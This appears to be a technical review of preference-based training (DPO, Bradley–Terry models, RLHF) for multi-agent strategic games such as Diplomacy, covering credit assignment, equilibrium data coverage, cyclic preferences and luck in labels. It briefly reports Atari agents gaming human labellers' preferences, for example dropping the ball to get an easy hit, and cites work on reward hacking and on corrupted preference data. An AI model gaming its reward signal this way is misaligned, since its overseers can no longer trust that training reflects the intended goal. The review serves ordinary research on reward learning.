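The conflict disappears if the units choose in sequence, as in DipLLM, and the fleet sees the army's order before choosing its own. The first label then favours the fleet supporting after the army has moved, and the last favours the fleet moving after the army has supported, so both can be satisfied at once. If the army still moves half the time and the fleet picks the matching order 90% of the time, each successful joint action has probability 0.45 and each failing one 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, the average DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.105, and the attack succeeds in 90% of games.

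Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) study a general version called the permutation game in *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?* Each of $N$ agents picks one of $N$ actions, and the team earns a reward only if all the actions differ. They prove that value decomposition, a common approach to training teams, cannot represent these rewards even with two agents. Value decomposition gives each agent separate values for its own actions and requires that the best joint action result from each agent picking its highest-valued action. If the army valued moving above supporting, the solution in which it supports could not count as equally good. If both units valued both orders equally, all four joint actions would count as equally good, including the two that earn no reward.

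Policies that choose actions in sequence can represent any joint policy. In the four-agent game, they learned all 24 solutions, while separate policies converged to one.

Separate policies can still learn one solution from fresh game results. If the army happens to move 60% of the time, the fleet wins 60% of the games in which it supports and 40% of those in which it moves. Training then makes the fleet support more often, which raises the army's win rate from moving. A fixed, balanced set of preference pairs doesn't reinforce one solution in this way, because the pairs stay the same when the policies change.

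A language model writes its orders one after another, even within a single reply, and each order depends on the text before it. Complete cancellation of this kind is therefore unlikely to explain DPO's failure in Diplomacy. A milder form of the problem remains because, as with DipLLM's own loss, a pointless order gets the same credit as the orders that made an attack succeed. This effect averages out only if the data also contain enough pairs in which that order belongs to the worse option.

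### Labels for a team and for its members

Several methods address this credit assignment problem for cooperative teams, in which all agents share one reward. They could also apply to the units of a single Diplomacy player if the other players' policies stayed fixed, but none is designed for opponents that learn or adapt.

In *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2025) collect a preference label for each agent as well as one for the team. Their example compares two recordings of a five-unit team in a StarCraft battle. Three units fight better in the first recording and two in the second, and the team label favours the first. A method that used only the team label would train the other two units to imitate their weaker performance.

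Kou and colleagues first train a network on 500 labelled pairs to predict the team's label and give each agent a score. The network then labels 3,000 more pairs for training the policy. The loss gives the most weight to high-scoring agents in the preferred recording and to low-scoring agents in the other one. This reversal lets training discourage the weak play in the less preferred recording without discouraging the good play. When they removed it, the average return on one dataset fell from 9.46 to 6.82.

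The method had a higher average return than two direct preference methods without agent weights in 20 of 24 datasets, which came from 12 battle maps. It had the highest return of all nine methods in 15 datasets, and it beat an offline method trained on the true rewards in 19. However, a script supplied the labels, basing the team labels on the true rewards and the individual labels on the skill of the policy controlling each agent. The method therefore had information about individual skill that the team's reward does not contain. A person would have to judge that skill by watching the battle, so the result does not show that preferences in general are a better signal than rewards.

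Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, use only team labels. Their method learns a value for each agent's actions, combines these values in a weighted sum, and fits the sum to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model. It then trains each agent to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those that belonged to valuable joint actions. The researchers found no human-labelled preference data for multi-agent reinforcement learning, so they produced labels in two ways. The first was to mark the recording from the better source as preferred, such as an expert dataset over a poor one, regardless of what happened in the battle. The second was to have GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, compare descriptions of the units' health, positions and other details.

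They used 2,000 pairs for each of 19 StarCraft tasks. The average win rates across the tasks were:

| Method | Rule-based labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate every preferred recording | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Train each agent separately on the team's labels | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| Add the agents' values with equal weights | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| O-MAPL, with learned weights | 35.1% | 38.5% |

Applying the team's label to each agent separately worked worse than simple imitation. Most of the improvement came from treating the label as information about the sum of the agents' values, and the learned weights added about three percentage points. In 18 of the 19 tasks, O-MAPL won more often with GPT-4o's labels than with the rule's. This is probably because GPT-4o could recognise a good battle even when it came from a poor dataset, which the rule could not do. However, Bui and colleagues do not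 measure how often either set of labels was right.

O-MAPL still produces a separate policy for each agent. In the port example, with balanced data, moving and supporting would receive equal total weight for each unit, so the attack would again succeed only half the time.

The same researchers turn game results into team labels in *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025). Their method compares the final rewards of two games, learns rewards for individual steps from the resulting pairs, and trains the agents with an algorithm related to PPO. It labels the first game as better whenever its reward is at least as high as the second's, so a tie always goes to the first game. If rewards reflected only wins and losses and the team won half its games, half of all random pairs would be ties, and their labels would be arbitrary. Graded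 rewards make ties less common.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026), each agent has its own teacher, who judges only that agent's contribution. The theoretical version of the method changes one agent's policy at a time and keeps the change if that agent's teacher prefers the result. Mu and colleagues prove that this process ends in an equilibrium, assuming that each teacher's preferences contain no cycles and that a teacher prefers a change exactly when it raises the team's expected reward. These assumptions rule out much of the ambiguity about which joint action is better.

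An equilibrium can also be a poor result for a team. Suppose Red's two units can hold their positions as well as move or support. If both hold, neither can take the port by changing its own order alone, so holding forever is an equilibrium. To take the port, both units must change their orders together.

The method learns a reward model for each agent and trains the team on the sum of the predicted rewards. The labels came from hand-written rules for each role. On three small navigation and communication tasks and a simulated phone production line, the method performed about as well as QMIX, a value-decomposition method trained on the true rewards, though slightly worse on one navigation task. It also beat two methods that used a single team label, but part of their disadvantage came from the test design. Whenever the agents' own labels conflicted, the researchers gave those two methods a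 random team label to imitate an overloaded human judge.

### When the right move depends on the opponent

Now suppose that Red must choose between attacking and holding. An attack gains 1 if the target is undefended and loses 1 if Blue defends it. Holding earns 0. If Blue defends with probability $q$, an attack earns on average

$$(1-q) - q = 1 - 2q.$$

The correct label therefore flips when $q$ passes one half. The table also shows the label noise if each label comes from a single game in which Red attacked.

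| Chance that Blue defends | Average reward for attacking | Better choice | Labels naming the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.6 | attack | 20% |
| 40% | +0.2 | attack | 40% |
| 50% | 0 | equal | not defined |
| 60% | −0.2 | hold | 40% |
| 80% | −0.6 | hold | 20% |

Near the turning point, a label based on a single game is almost useless on its own. Labels become more accurate if the labeller averages more games. At a 40% chance of defence, using the average of 101 games instead of one game reduces the share of wrong labels from 40% to about 2%. Averaging works only while Blue's policy stays the same.

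Averaging can also hide differences between opponents. Suppose half the labels come from games against cautious players, who defend 80% of the time, and half from games against reckless players, who defend 20% of the time. Overall, half the labels favour attacking, so DPO learns no preference, although holding is clearly better against one group and attacking against the other. Collecting more labels the same way would not help. The policy's input must include information about the opponent, such as its earlier moves, so that DPO can treat the two groups as different situations.

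Game results do not remove this difficulty, because wins and losses also cancel out across the same mixture of opponents. On-policy training at least uses games against the current opponents.

Sometimes there is no better action to label. In the earlier standoff between Red and Blue, both sides choose each of their two plans half the time at equilibrium, so each of Red's plans wins half its games. More generally, when an equilibrium policy mixes several actions, they all have the same expected reward, because otherwise the player would gain by choosing the best one more often. The proportions still matter, since Blue can exploit a predictable Red, but labels for single actions at the equilibrium contain no information about them.

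### Which games must the data contain?

An alternative is to learn policies for all players at once and look for an equilibrium. "Joint action" now means the moves of all players together. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines what preference data this requires. The data are pairs of recorded games, with a separate preference label from each player's point of view. The theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that rewards are a linear function of known features of the game.

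They measure the distance from equilibrium with the Nash gap:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \sum_i \left[\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)\right].$$

Here $V_i$ is player $i$'s expected total reward, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies. The expression in brackets is the most player $i$ could gain by changing only its own policy. The gap is zero at an equilibrium.

Earlier work showed that, for a single agent, it is enough for the data to cover the best policy well, because the algorithm can avoid actions it has little data on. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is not enough in a game with several players. Their proof uses two small games, shown here with new names for the plans. Red wants a high number and Blue wants a low one.

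| Joint action | Red's reward in game 1 | Red's reward in game 2 | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red north, Blue east | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Red south, Blue west | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Red north, Blue west | 1 | 0 | no |
| Red south, Blue east | 0 | 1 | no |

The equilibrium is north and east in game 1, and south and west in game 2. The data contain both joint actions, but they give Red the same reward, so the labels split evenly in both games. Collecting more of these labels therefore can't help determine which game the players are in.

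If Red goes north with probability $p$ and Blue goes east with probability $q$, the Nash gap is $\frac{1}{2}(1-p) + \frac{1}{2}(1-q)$ in game 1 and $\frac{1}{2}p + \frac{1}{2}q$ in game 2. These gaps always add up to 1, so any policy the algorithm chooses has a gap of at least 0.5 in one of the games, where rewards range only from 0 to 1.

The missing information is what happens when one player deviates. In game 1, Red needs to know what happens if it goes south while Blue still goes east, and Blue needs to know what happens if it goes west while Red still goes north. Zhang and colleagues say that data have "unilateral coverage" if they contain the equilibrium and all such one-player deviations, and they prove that an algorithm can learn an approximate equilibrium from such data. The data need not include cases where several players deviate together.

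Covering only an equilibrium and its one-player deviations takes far less data than covering every joint action. Suppose seven players each have 1,000 possible choices on one turn, roughly as in the opening of Diplomacy, so there are $10^{21}$ joint actions. If the equilibrium uses one choice per player, the equilibrium and its one-player deviations make up only 6,994 of them. But a collection of games between strong players may still lack many of these, because strong players rarely make the bad moves needed for comparison with the good ones.

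The algorithm in the proof estimates each player's rewards from the labels, with a margin of uncertainty. For every possible policy, it compares a pessimistic estimate of what the players earn with an optimistic estimate of what each could earn by deviating. It then chooses the policy with the smallest difference. This takes too much computation for a realistic game, so Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler method that learns a reward model and penalises actions that are rare in the data.

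The experiments varied the composition of the data but kept the amount constant. In Overcooked, two agents work together in a kitchen. In Reference, each of two agents must reach a target that only the other knows at first. Higher scores are better in both games.

| Games in the data | Overcooked | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Equal parts expert, one weaker agent, all weaker, and random | 238.9 | −18.9 |
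| Half expert, a quarter with one weaker agent, a quarter random | 221.8 | −18.8 |
| Three quarters expert, a quarter random | 35.3 | −18.8 |
| All expert | 3.4 | −29.0 |

In Overcooked, replacing a quarter of the data with games in which one agent was weaker raised the score from 35.3 to 221.8. In Reference, adding random games was enough. In Spread, where agents must cover several landmarks, the mix of data made almost no difference, and in Tag, a chasing game, expert data mattered more than variety. The pattern also depended on the learning method. One alternative scored only 16.6 in Overcooked with the most varied dataset and zero with all the others.

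These experiments support the advice to include deviations, but they do not test learning an equilibrium between opponents. The trained agents always worked as a team, and in Tag the researchers fixed the policy of the agent being chased. The researchers also simulated the labels from the agents' returns with the Bradley–Terry model.

Incorrect labels make coverage more important. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker has changed a share $\epsilon$ of the data in the most harmful way. If the data cover every direction in which the features of the game can vary, the part of the Nash gap caused by corruption grows almost in proportion to $\epsilon$. With only unilateral coverage, the paper's bound grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% halves the bound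 instead of cutting it to about a quarter.

Collecting more data with the same share of corruption does not remove this term. Bad luck in individual games is less harmful, because random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model average out. Nika and colleagues also give a faster algorithm for a weaker goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a common plan may coordinate the players' moves and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. Their theory and that of Zhang and colleagues both cover cooperative games and games with conflicting interests.

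### Plans that beat one another in a circle

Some preferences are intransitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a strategy game, an early rush may beat investing in growth, growth may beat building fortifications, and fortifications may beat the rush. Suppose the percentages below are win rates when these plans play each other.

| | Against rush | Against growth | Against fortifications |
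|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Growth | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Fortifications | 80% | 20% | 50% |

Each plan has a best reply, which wins 80% of the time. But the Bradley–Terry model must give each plan a single score. If the data contain the same number of games between each pair of plans, every plan wins half its games, and the best fit gives all three the same score. The model then predicts a 50% chance for every match, and DPO stays at its reference policy.

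Uneven data can make the result worse. Suppose 80% of the labels compare rush with growth, and each of the other two pairs supplies 10%. The best-fitting scores are about 0.54 for rush, 0 for fortifications and −0.54 for growth. Rush scores highest only because so many of the labels compare it with growth. A DPO policy that starts from equal probabilities and fits these scores with $\beta = 0.1$ chooses rush 99.5% of the time. An opponent who builds fortifications beats this policy in about 80% of games.

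These cycles arise when plans are labelled by playing them against each other. If each plan instead receives one number, such as its win rate against a fixed group of opponents, the plans can always be ranked. DipLLM labelled data by the size of a computed reward, so cycles are unlikely to have caused ambiguity there, provided that each joint action in a position had a single value. Reward-based training can still cycle during self-play, because each new policy changes which reply earns the most reward.

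Another approach treats the preference itself as a two-player game instead of assuming a single score. Each player chooses a policy, which produces an option, and the player whose option the labeller prefers wins. At the equilibrium, no other policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time. In the example above, the equilibrium policy chooses each plan one third of the time.

A simple algorithm can approach this solution through self-play. It samples two options from the current policy, obtains a label, and raises the probability of options that often win against the current mixture. Suppose the policy chooses rush 60% of the time and each of the other plans 20%. Against this mixture, fortifications win 62% of comparisons, rush 50% and growth 38%, so the update favours fortifications, although a single Bradley–Terry score might still rank rush first. As fortifications become common,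 growth becomes the better reply. The policy may keep cycling through the three plans, but its average over many small updates approaches equal proportions. Penalising distance from a reference policy can make the policy itself converge, but the result then depends partly on the reference.

Such methods also need suitable data. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives an error bound for learning this kind of equilibrium from a fixed dataset. The bound depends on whichever opposing policy offers the best compromise between being well covered by the data and being close to the strongest reply. This is more flexible than unilateral coverage, which would require data on the equilibrium policy against every opposing policy, with the worst-covered opponent determining the bound. However, the equilibrium is between two policies competing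 for a labeller's approval. In a seven-player game such as Diplomacy, a policy that wins this contest could still leave a player with much to gain by deviating.

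## Why are long-term plans hard to label?

A plan that takes many turns is hard to label, even when its moves fit together and the opponents' policies never change. Its result comes late, and much of what happens in between has nothing to do with the plan's quality. A label can come from a finished game or from a person who watches the play, and the two sources lead to different kinds of errors.

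### Luck in a finished game

Suppose move A leads to a win in 60% of games and move B in 50%. A program plays one game with each move and labels the move that won as better.

| | Win with B | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| Win with A | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, tie | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, label favours A |
| Loss with A | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, label favours B | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, tie |

Half of all comparisons are ties, which yield no label. In the other half, 20 of 50 labels favour B, so the label noise is 40%.

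Playing more games reduces label noise slowly. If the program plays ten games with each move and favours the one with more wins, the noise falls to 30%. With a hundred games per move, it falls to about 7%, but each label then requires 200 games. If A wins only 52% of games instead of 60%, the noise with one game per move is 48%. Most moves in a long game probably change the chance of winning by only a few points, because so many later moves also affect the result.

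Noisy labels still contain information. If the program compares A and B many times from the same position, the labels split 60 to 40 in favor of A. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that picks each move half the time, DPO would learn to choose A 60% of the time. But a long game rarely returns to the same position. Each position may supply just one label, so the model has to learn the pattern from positions that are similar but not identical. Outcome rewards are noisy because of the same luck.

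### What does a person compare?

A person watching the game can judge the moves and ignore a lucky result. Whether people do this depends on what they compare. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested two possibilities in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*.

Most training methods assume that a judge adds up the rewards within each clip and tends to prefer the higher total, known as the partial return. If the two clips have totals $G_1$ and $G_2$, the Bradley–Terry model gives the first a chance of $\sigma(G_1 - G_2)$ of being preferred. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret instead, which measures how far the decisions fell short of the best ones:

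$$R = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the total reward a perfect player could expect from state $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is what that player could expect after first taking action $a_t$. A clip with only perfect decisions has zero regret. The first clip's chance of being preferred is now $\sigma(R_2 - R_1)$.

The two models differ on a sacrifice that leads to a larger gain later. Suppose Red earns 1 for each port it gains and loses 1 for each port it gives up, and chance plays no part. Red can abandon a port this turn, which frees its fleet to take three ports afterwards. Or it can capture a port this turn, which leaves its forces too scattered to gain any more.

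| | Sacrifice | Quick capture |
|---|---|---|
| Reward within the clip | −1 | +1 |
| Best reward still available afterwards | 3 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of being preferred, by partial return | 12% | 88% |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 73% | 27% |

If both clips continued to the end of the game with perfect play, they would earn 2 and 1, and both models would give the sacrifice a 73% chance of being preferred. Knox and colleagues show that the two models agree whenever two clips start from the same position, run to the end and involve no chance. In chess, Go and other games with no reward until the end, every clip from the middle of a game has the same partial return, so a judge who went by partial return would have no preference between them.

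Judging by regret requires recognizing good play, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less realistic when the judge has little expertise. In a game with several players, the judge must also predict what the opponents will do next.

When a game involves chance, a good decision can lead to a bad result. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) considers a third model, in which a judge adds the change in the position's value to the rewards in the clip. This is equivalent to judging by regret when there is no chance involved, but otherwise the judge also gives credit for luck. Suppose a win is worth 1, and a judge watches a game in which move A lost and another in which move B won. Move A still has zero regret and move B a regret of 0.1, so a judge who compares regret tends to prefer A. A judge who compares the change in value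 prefers B, which is the same error as labelling by win or loss.

Ranking results also hides how much they matter. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth +0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9. In both cases, a judge who always prefers the higher reward ranks the prize above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so these labels can't show whether the gamble is wise, no matter how many are collected.

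To find out which model fits real people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online for a delivery task on a 10-by-10 grid. They taught participants the rewards as amounts of money, let them drive the vehicle themselves, and then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Guessing gives a prediction loss of 0.69. The partial return model reduced it to 0.62 and the regret model to 0.57. Regret therefore fit better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. A loss of 0.57 means the model typically gave a probability of about 0.57 to the answer a person chose.

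Many training methods treat human labels as comparisons of reward. If people are actually comparing decisions, these methods learn something closer to an advantage than a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this confusion.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to compare clips by a chosen model of preference, based on either regret or partial return. Showing people each clip's calculated regret or partial return brought their answers close to the chosen model, and so did training them to apply it. Rewording the question had a weaker effect, significant only for some models and settings. The effect of training disappeared when people had to apply it to a new task, possibly because they were tired. Displaying regret requires knowing the value of every position, and a developer who knew that for a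 strategic game would hardly need human labels.

### How well do people label play?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an influential early test of preference labels on seven Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. The researchers fitted a reward model to 5,500 of these labels and trained an agent on the model's scores. They trained other agents on either the game's true score or synthetic labels, which a program produced by comparing the points earned in each clip.

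| Game | Synthetic labels compared with the true score | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | equal or close | mostly similar to synthetic labels or slightly worse |
| Seaquest | close in the end, but slower | mostly similar to synthetic labels or slightly worse |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | clear progress, but never equal | mostly similar to synthetic labels or slightly worse |
| Q*bert | close in the end, but slower | never got past the first level |
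| Enduro | both had difficulty learning | better than the true score |

The human-label results come from one run per game and the others are averages of three runs, so small differences mean little. Enduro is a racing game in which the agent scores by passing other cars. An untrained agent rarely does this by chance, so the score gives it little to learn from. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, so their labels worked as a shaped reward. In Q*bert, the researchers suspect that short clips were too confusing to judge.

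The instructions told contractors to choose the clip in which better things happened, to consider only what they saw, and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This amounts to asking for partial return, so a contractor who followed the instructions would have marked down a good sacrifice.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had contractors label clips of about 1.7 seconds from nine Atari games, and found that between 5% and 10% of the labels were wrong. When the researchers added mistakes at that rate to synthetic labels, the agents' performance fell little in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long exploration.

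Human labels gave better results than synthetic ones only in BeamRider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes were part of the reason, but people also had their own ideas about good play. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Rewarding intermediate steps that looked useful helped in Enduro but did harm in these three games.

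Judging which of two short clips shows better events is much easier than judging which of two openings leads to more wins, so the error rate of 5% to 10% does not show how often people misjudge strategy. All of these experiments also used tasks with a single learning agent.

There is less evidence about people judging several agents, and the team labels described earlier came from programs and a language model. In *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people watched recordings of a team playing Overcooked and commented in words. A language model identified which agent each comment concerned and turned the comment into a reward. For example, a comment that the red chef should fetch the onion became a reward for moving closer to the onion. With at most five rounds of comments, the teams outperformed those trained by existing methods. Unlike a preference label, such a comment specifies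 which agent should change and how. But none of these experiments measured how accurately people compare joint plans in a competitive game with several players, so the accuracy of human labels for a game like Diplomacy is still unknown.

### Short clips and whole games

A longer clip shows more of a plan's consequences. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less so per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest length at which this was true, which was a sensible way to save human time in an arcade game. But in a strategic game, a clip may have to cover many turns to show a sacrifice paying off.

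Comparing complete games solves that problem, and in games without chance it also removes the disagreement between partial return and regret. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) compares complete recordings partly for this reason, although its labels are simulated. But a complete recording contains many decisions, and the label does not show which of them to change. The paper's method starts from a hand-written reward and learns corrections to it. When a label contradicts that reward, the method can raise the reward for the preferred recording or lower it for the other. It favours lowering the other recording's reward, on the assumption that hand-written rewards usually err by over-rewarding some unwanted behaviour.

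### Spreading one label over many moves

Without such an assumption, the Bradley–Terry model barely constrains how credit is divided among turns, because it uses only the sum of the rewards in each recording. Suppose the preferred plan lasts four turns and its learned rewards add up to 2 more than the other plan's. The model gives the label a probability of 0.88 whether the whole difference comes from one decisive turn or each turn contributes 0.5.

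In practice, the learned rewards tend to vary too little over time. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted the rewards that a standard method learned for a simulated robot closing a box. These were almost flat, while the true reward varied strongly over time. Once the summed rewards favour the right recording, the loss changes them less and less.

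Their remedy uses a recording of an expert doing the same task. For each step in a labelled recording, the program finds the most similar step in the expert's recording and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. The step's weight is

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\kappa)}{\sum_{k} \exp(-d_k/\kappa)},$$

where $\kappa$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the closest matches. The Bradley–Terry model then uses the weighted sum of rewards, so a label mostly affects the steps that resemble expert behaviour. Gao and colleagues tested this on eight robot tasks with one expert recording. Averaged over the tasks, the success rates were:

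| Method | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 45% | 42% |
| Direct learning from preferences, without a reward model | 24% | 29% |
| Weights from the expert recording | 62% | 69% |

Doubling the number of labels did not improve the standard model, which suggests that it was limited more by a lack of information about individual steps than by a lack of labels. The weighted method also had the benefit of the expert recording, which the other two did not use.

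In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) use no expert. They train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next state from the earlier ones. The network's attention weights show how much each earlier step contributed to the prediction. The program divides the recording's predicted total reward among its steps in proportion to these weights, and an extra loss term pulls the learned rewards towards these shares. The method recovered on average 20% more reward than existing methods on one set of robot tasks and 15% more on another. On the first set, it sometimes needed only half as many labels to reach a success rate of 80%.

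Both methods depend on a guess about which steps matter, and the guess may suit robots better than strategic games. Two chess positions can differ by one pawn and have opposite results, so a position close to an expert's can have a very different value. A step can also help predict the future without being a good or bad decision. For example, a forced move can change the position completely even though the player had no choice. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that importance for prediction is not the same as value, so they use the weights only to guide the learned rewards.

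### What an opponent's reply does to DPO

DPO's original derivation covers a single decision. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) extends it to several turns. The paper's agent solves mathematics problems by writing code, reading the output and continuing. In a game, the action $a_h$ would be all the orders one player gives on turn $h$, and the next state $s_{h+1}$ would also depend on the other players' orders.

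The derivation works backwards from the last turn, $H$. Let $u$ be the reward at the end. The last turn is an ordinary DPO problem, with $Q_H = u$. On every earlier turn, the expected value of the next position takes the place of the reward:

$$Q_h(s_h, a_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h, a_h\big], \qquad V_h(s_h) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_h) \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_h(s_h,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

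$V_h$ is the $\beta \log Z$ of the single-turn derivation. It equals the reward the best policy can expect from that position, minus the penalty for leaving the reference policy. As before, the best policy satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)} = Q_h(s_h, a_h) - V_h(s_h).$$

Adding these equations over all the turns and rearranging gives

$$u = \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)} + V_1(s_1) + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \Big(V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h, a_h\big]\Big).$$

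DPO compares two plans by their sums of logarithms. $V_1(s_1)$ cancels if both plans start from the same position. The remaining sum measures luck, or how much better the new position was on each turn than the player could have expected when choosing its orders.

The luck term is zero if the earlier states and the chosen action fully determine the next state. This is usually true of a program that runs code, since the same code produces the same output. Xiong and colleagues can therefore drop the term and use the ordinary DPO loss with the logarithms summed over the turns. They count only the text the agent wrote, not the program's output. Repeated rounds of training on new solutions raised one seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems from 46.1% to 51.2%.

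Diplomacy has no dice, and the same orders from all seven players always produce the same new position. But a player chooses its own orders without knowing the others'. In the two-player case, the chance that Red's orders lead to state $s'$ is the total probability of all the orders from Blue that would produce it:

$$P(s' \mid s, a_{\text{Red}}) = \sum_{a_{\text{Blue}} \,:\, (s,\, a_{\text{Red}},\, a_{\text{Blue}}) \to s'} \pi_{\text{Blue}}(a_{\text{Blue}} \mid s).$$

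An opponent that varies its orders affects Red the same way dice would. Xiong and colleagues give conversations with a person or another language model as a similar case, and warn that in such cases their loss is biased and cannot lead to the best policy. In Diplomacy, the luck term would vanish only if every opponent were completely predictable, and good players avoid being predictable.

The opening example shows how large the term can be. Suppose Blue's reply settles the game, so the position afterwards is worth either 1 or 0 to Red. On average, move A leads to a position worth 0.6 and move B to one worth 0.5.

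| Results | Difference in reward, A minus B | Part due to the moves | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins, B loses | +1 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| A loses, B wins | −1 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| Both win or both lose | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Luck averages to zero over many games, and PPO's updates are proportional to the reward, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out. A label records only which reward was larger, so the cancellation fails. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an even reference policy, a policy that maximises the penalised objective would choose move A 73% of the time, whereas one trained with DPO on the decisive win-or-loss labels would choose it 98% of the time.

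DPO at least favours the better move in that example, but it may not when rewards can take more than two values. Suppose a raid gains one port nine times out of ten but loses twelve ports the tenth time, while holding changes nothing. The raid loses 0.3 ports on average, yet 90% of labels based on single results favour it. DPO would train the agent to raid, and more labels of the same kind would only strengthen that preference. The search values behind DipLLM's training average over many possible replies, which removes much of this luck. If its DPO labels had compared rewards from single games, the luck would have remained.

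Longer plans are harder to label because they leave more room for other players' replies, which also affect the result. Suppose that each reply typically raises or lowers a player's chance of winning by five percentage points, independently of the other replies. Over 16 replies, the total shift is typically $5 \times \sqrt{16} = 20$ points, which can easily hide the two points that one better move adds.

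Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network to estimate the luck term and adding the estimate to the DPO loss as a margin, though they leave this to future work. DPO would then need the kind of network it was designed to avoid, and they note that this would make it harder to distinguish from ordinary reinforcement learning.

Labels based on regret would also avoid the problem. The equation for the best policy shows that each logarithm in the DPO sum equals $Q_h - V_h$, the negative of that turn's regret with the penalty included. If judges compared regret in this sense, the summed DPO loss would match their labels exactly, with no luck term, and the two plans would not need to start from the same position. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes contrastive preference learning, which uses this connection to train a policy directly on preferences.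 However, judges would have to estimate how good each move was against everything the opponents might have done, which is much of what the agent has to learn.

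## Why can DPO leave an agent worse than it started?

Xu and colleagues blame noisy labels for the DPO agent's score of 1.2% in Diplomacy. If DPO started from the untrained model that ordered one unit at a time, which scored 9.9%, training removed most of the agent's skill. Partly random labels could easily explain a lack of improvement, but it is harder to see how they would make the agent play worse.

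### Random errors with plenty of data

Suppose many labels compare moves A and B in the same position, and a share $q$ of them favours A. Let $h$ measure how far training has shifted the policy towards A:

$$h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}.$$

The average DPO loss is $-q \log \sigma(\beta h) - (1-q) \log \sigma(-\beta h)$. Its slope is $\beta\,[\sigma(\beta h) - q]$, which is zero when

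$$h = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The fitted shift is therefore the log-odds of the label divided by $\beta$. The table shows how much the odds of A against B change if A is the better move.

| Labels favouring A | Change in odds, $\beta = 1$ | Change in odds, $\beta = 0.1$ | Probability of A from an even start, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | none | 50% |
| 55% | 1.2-fold | 7.4-fold | 88% |
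| 60% | 1.5-fold | 58-fold | 98% |
| 70% | 2.3-fold | 4,800-fold | 99.98% |

As random errors approach 50%, the policy returns to the reference. With enough data, random noise alone can't make the agent worse than the reference in this position, because the better move still receives most of the labels.

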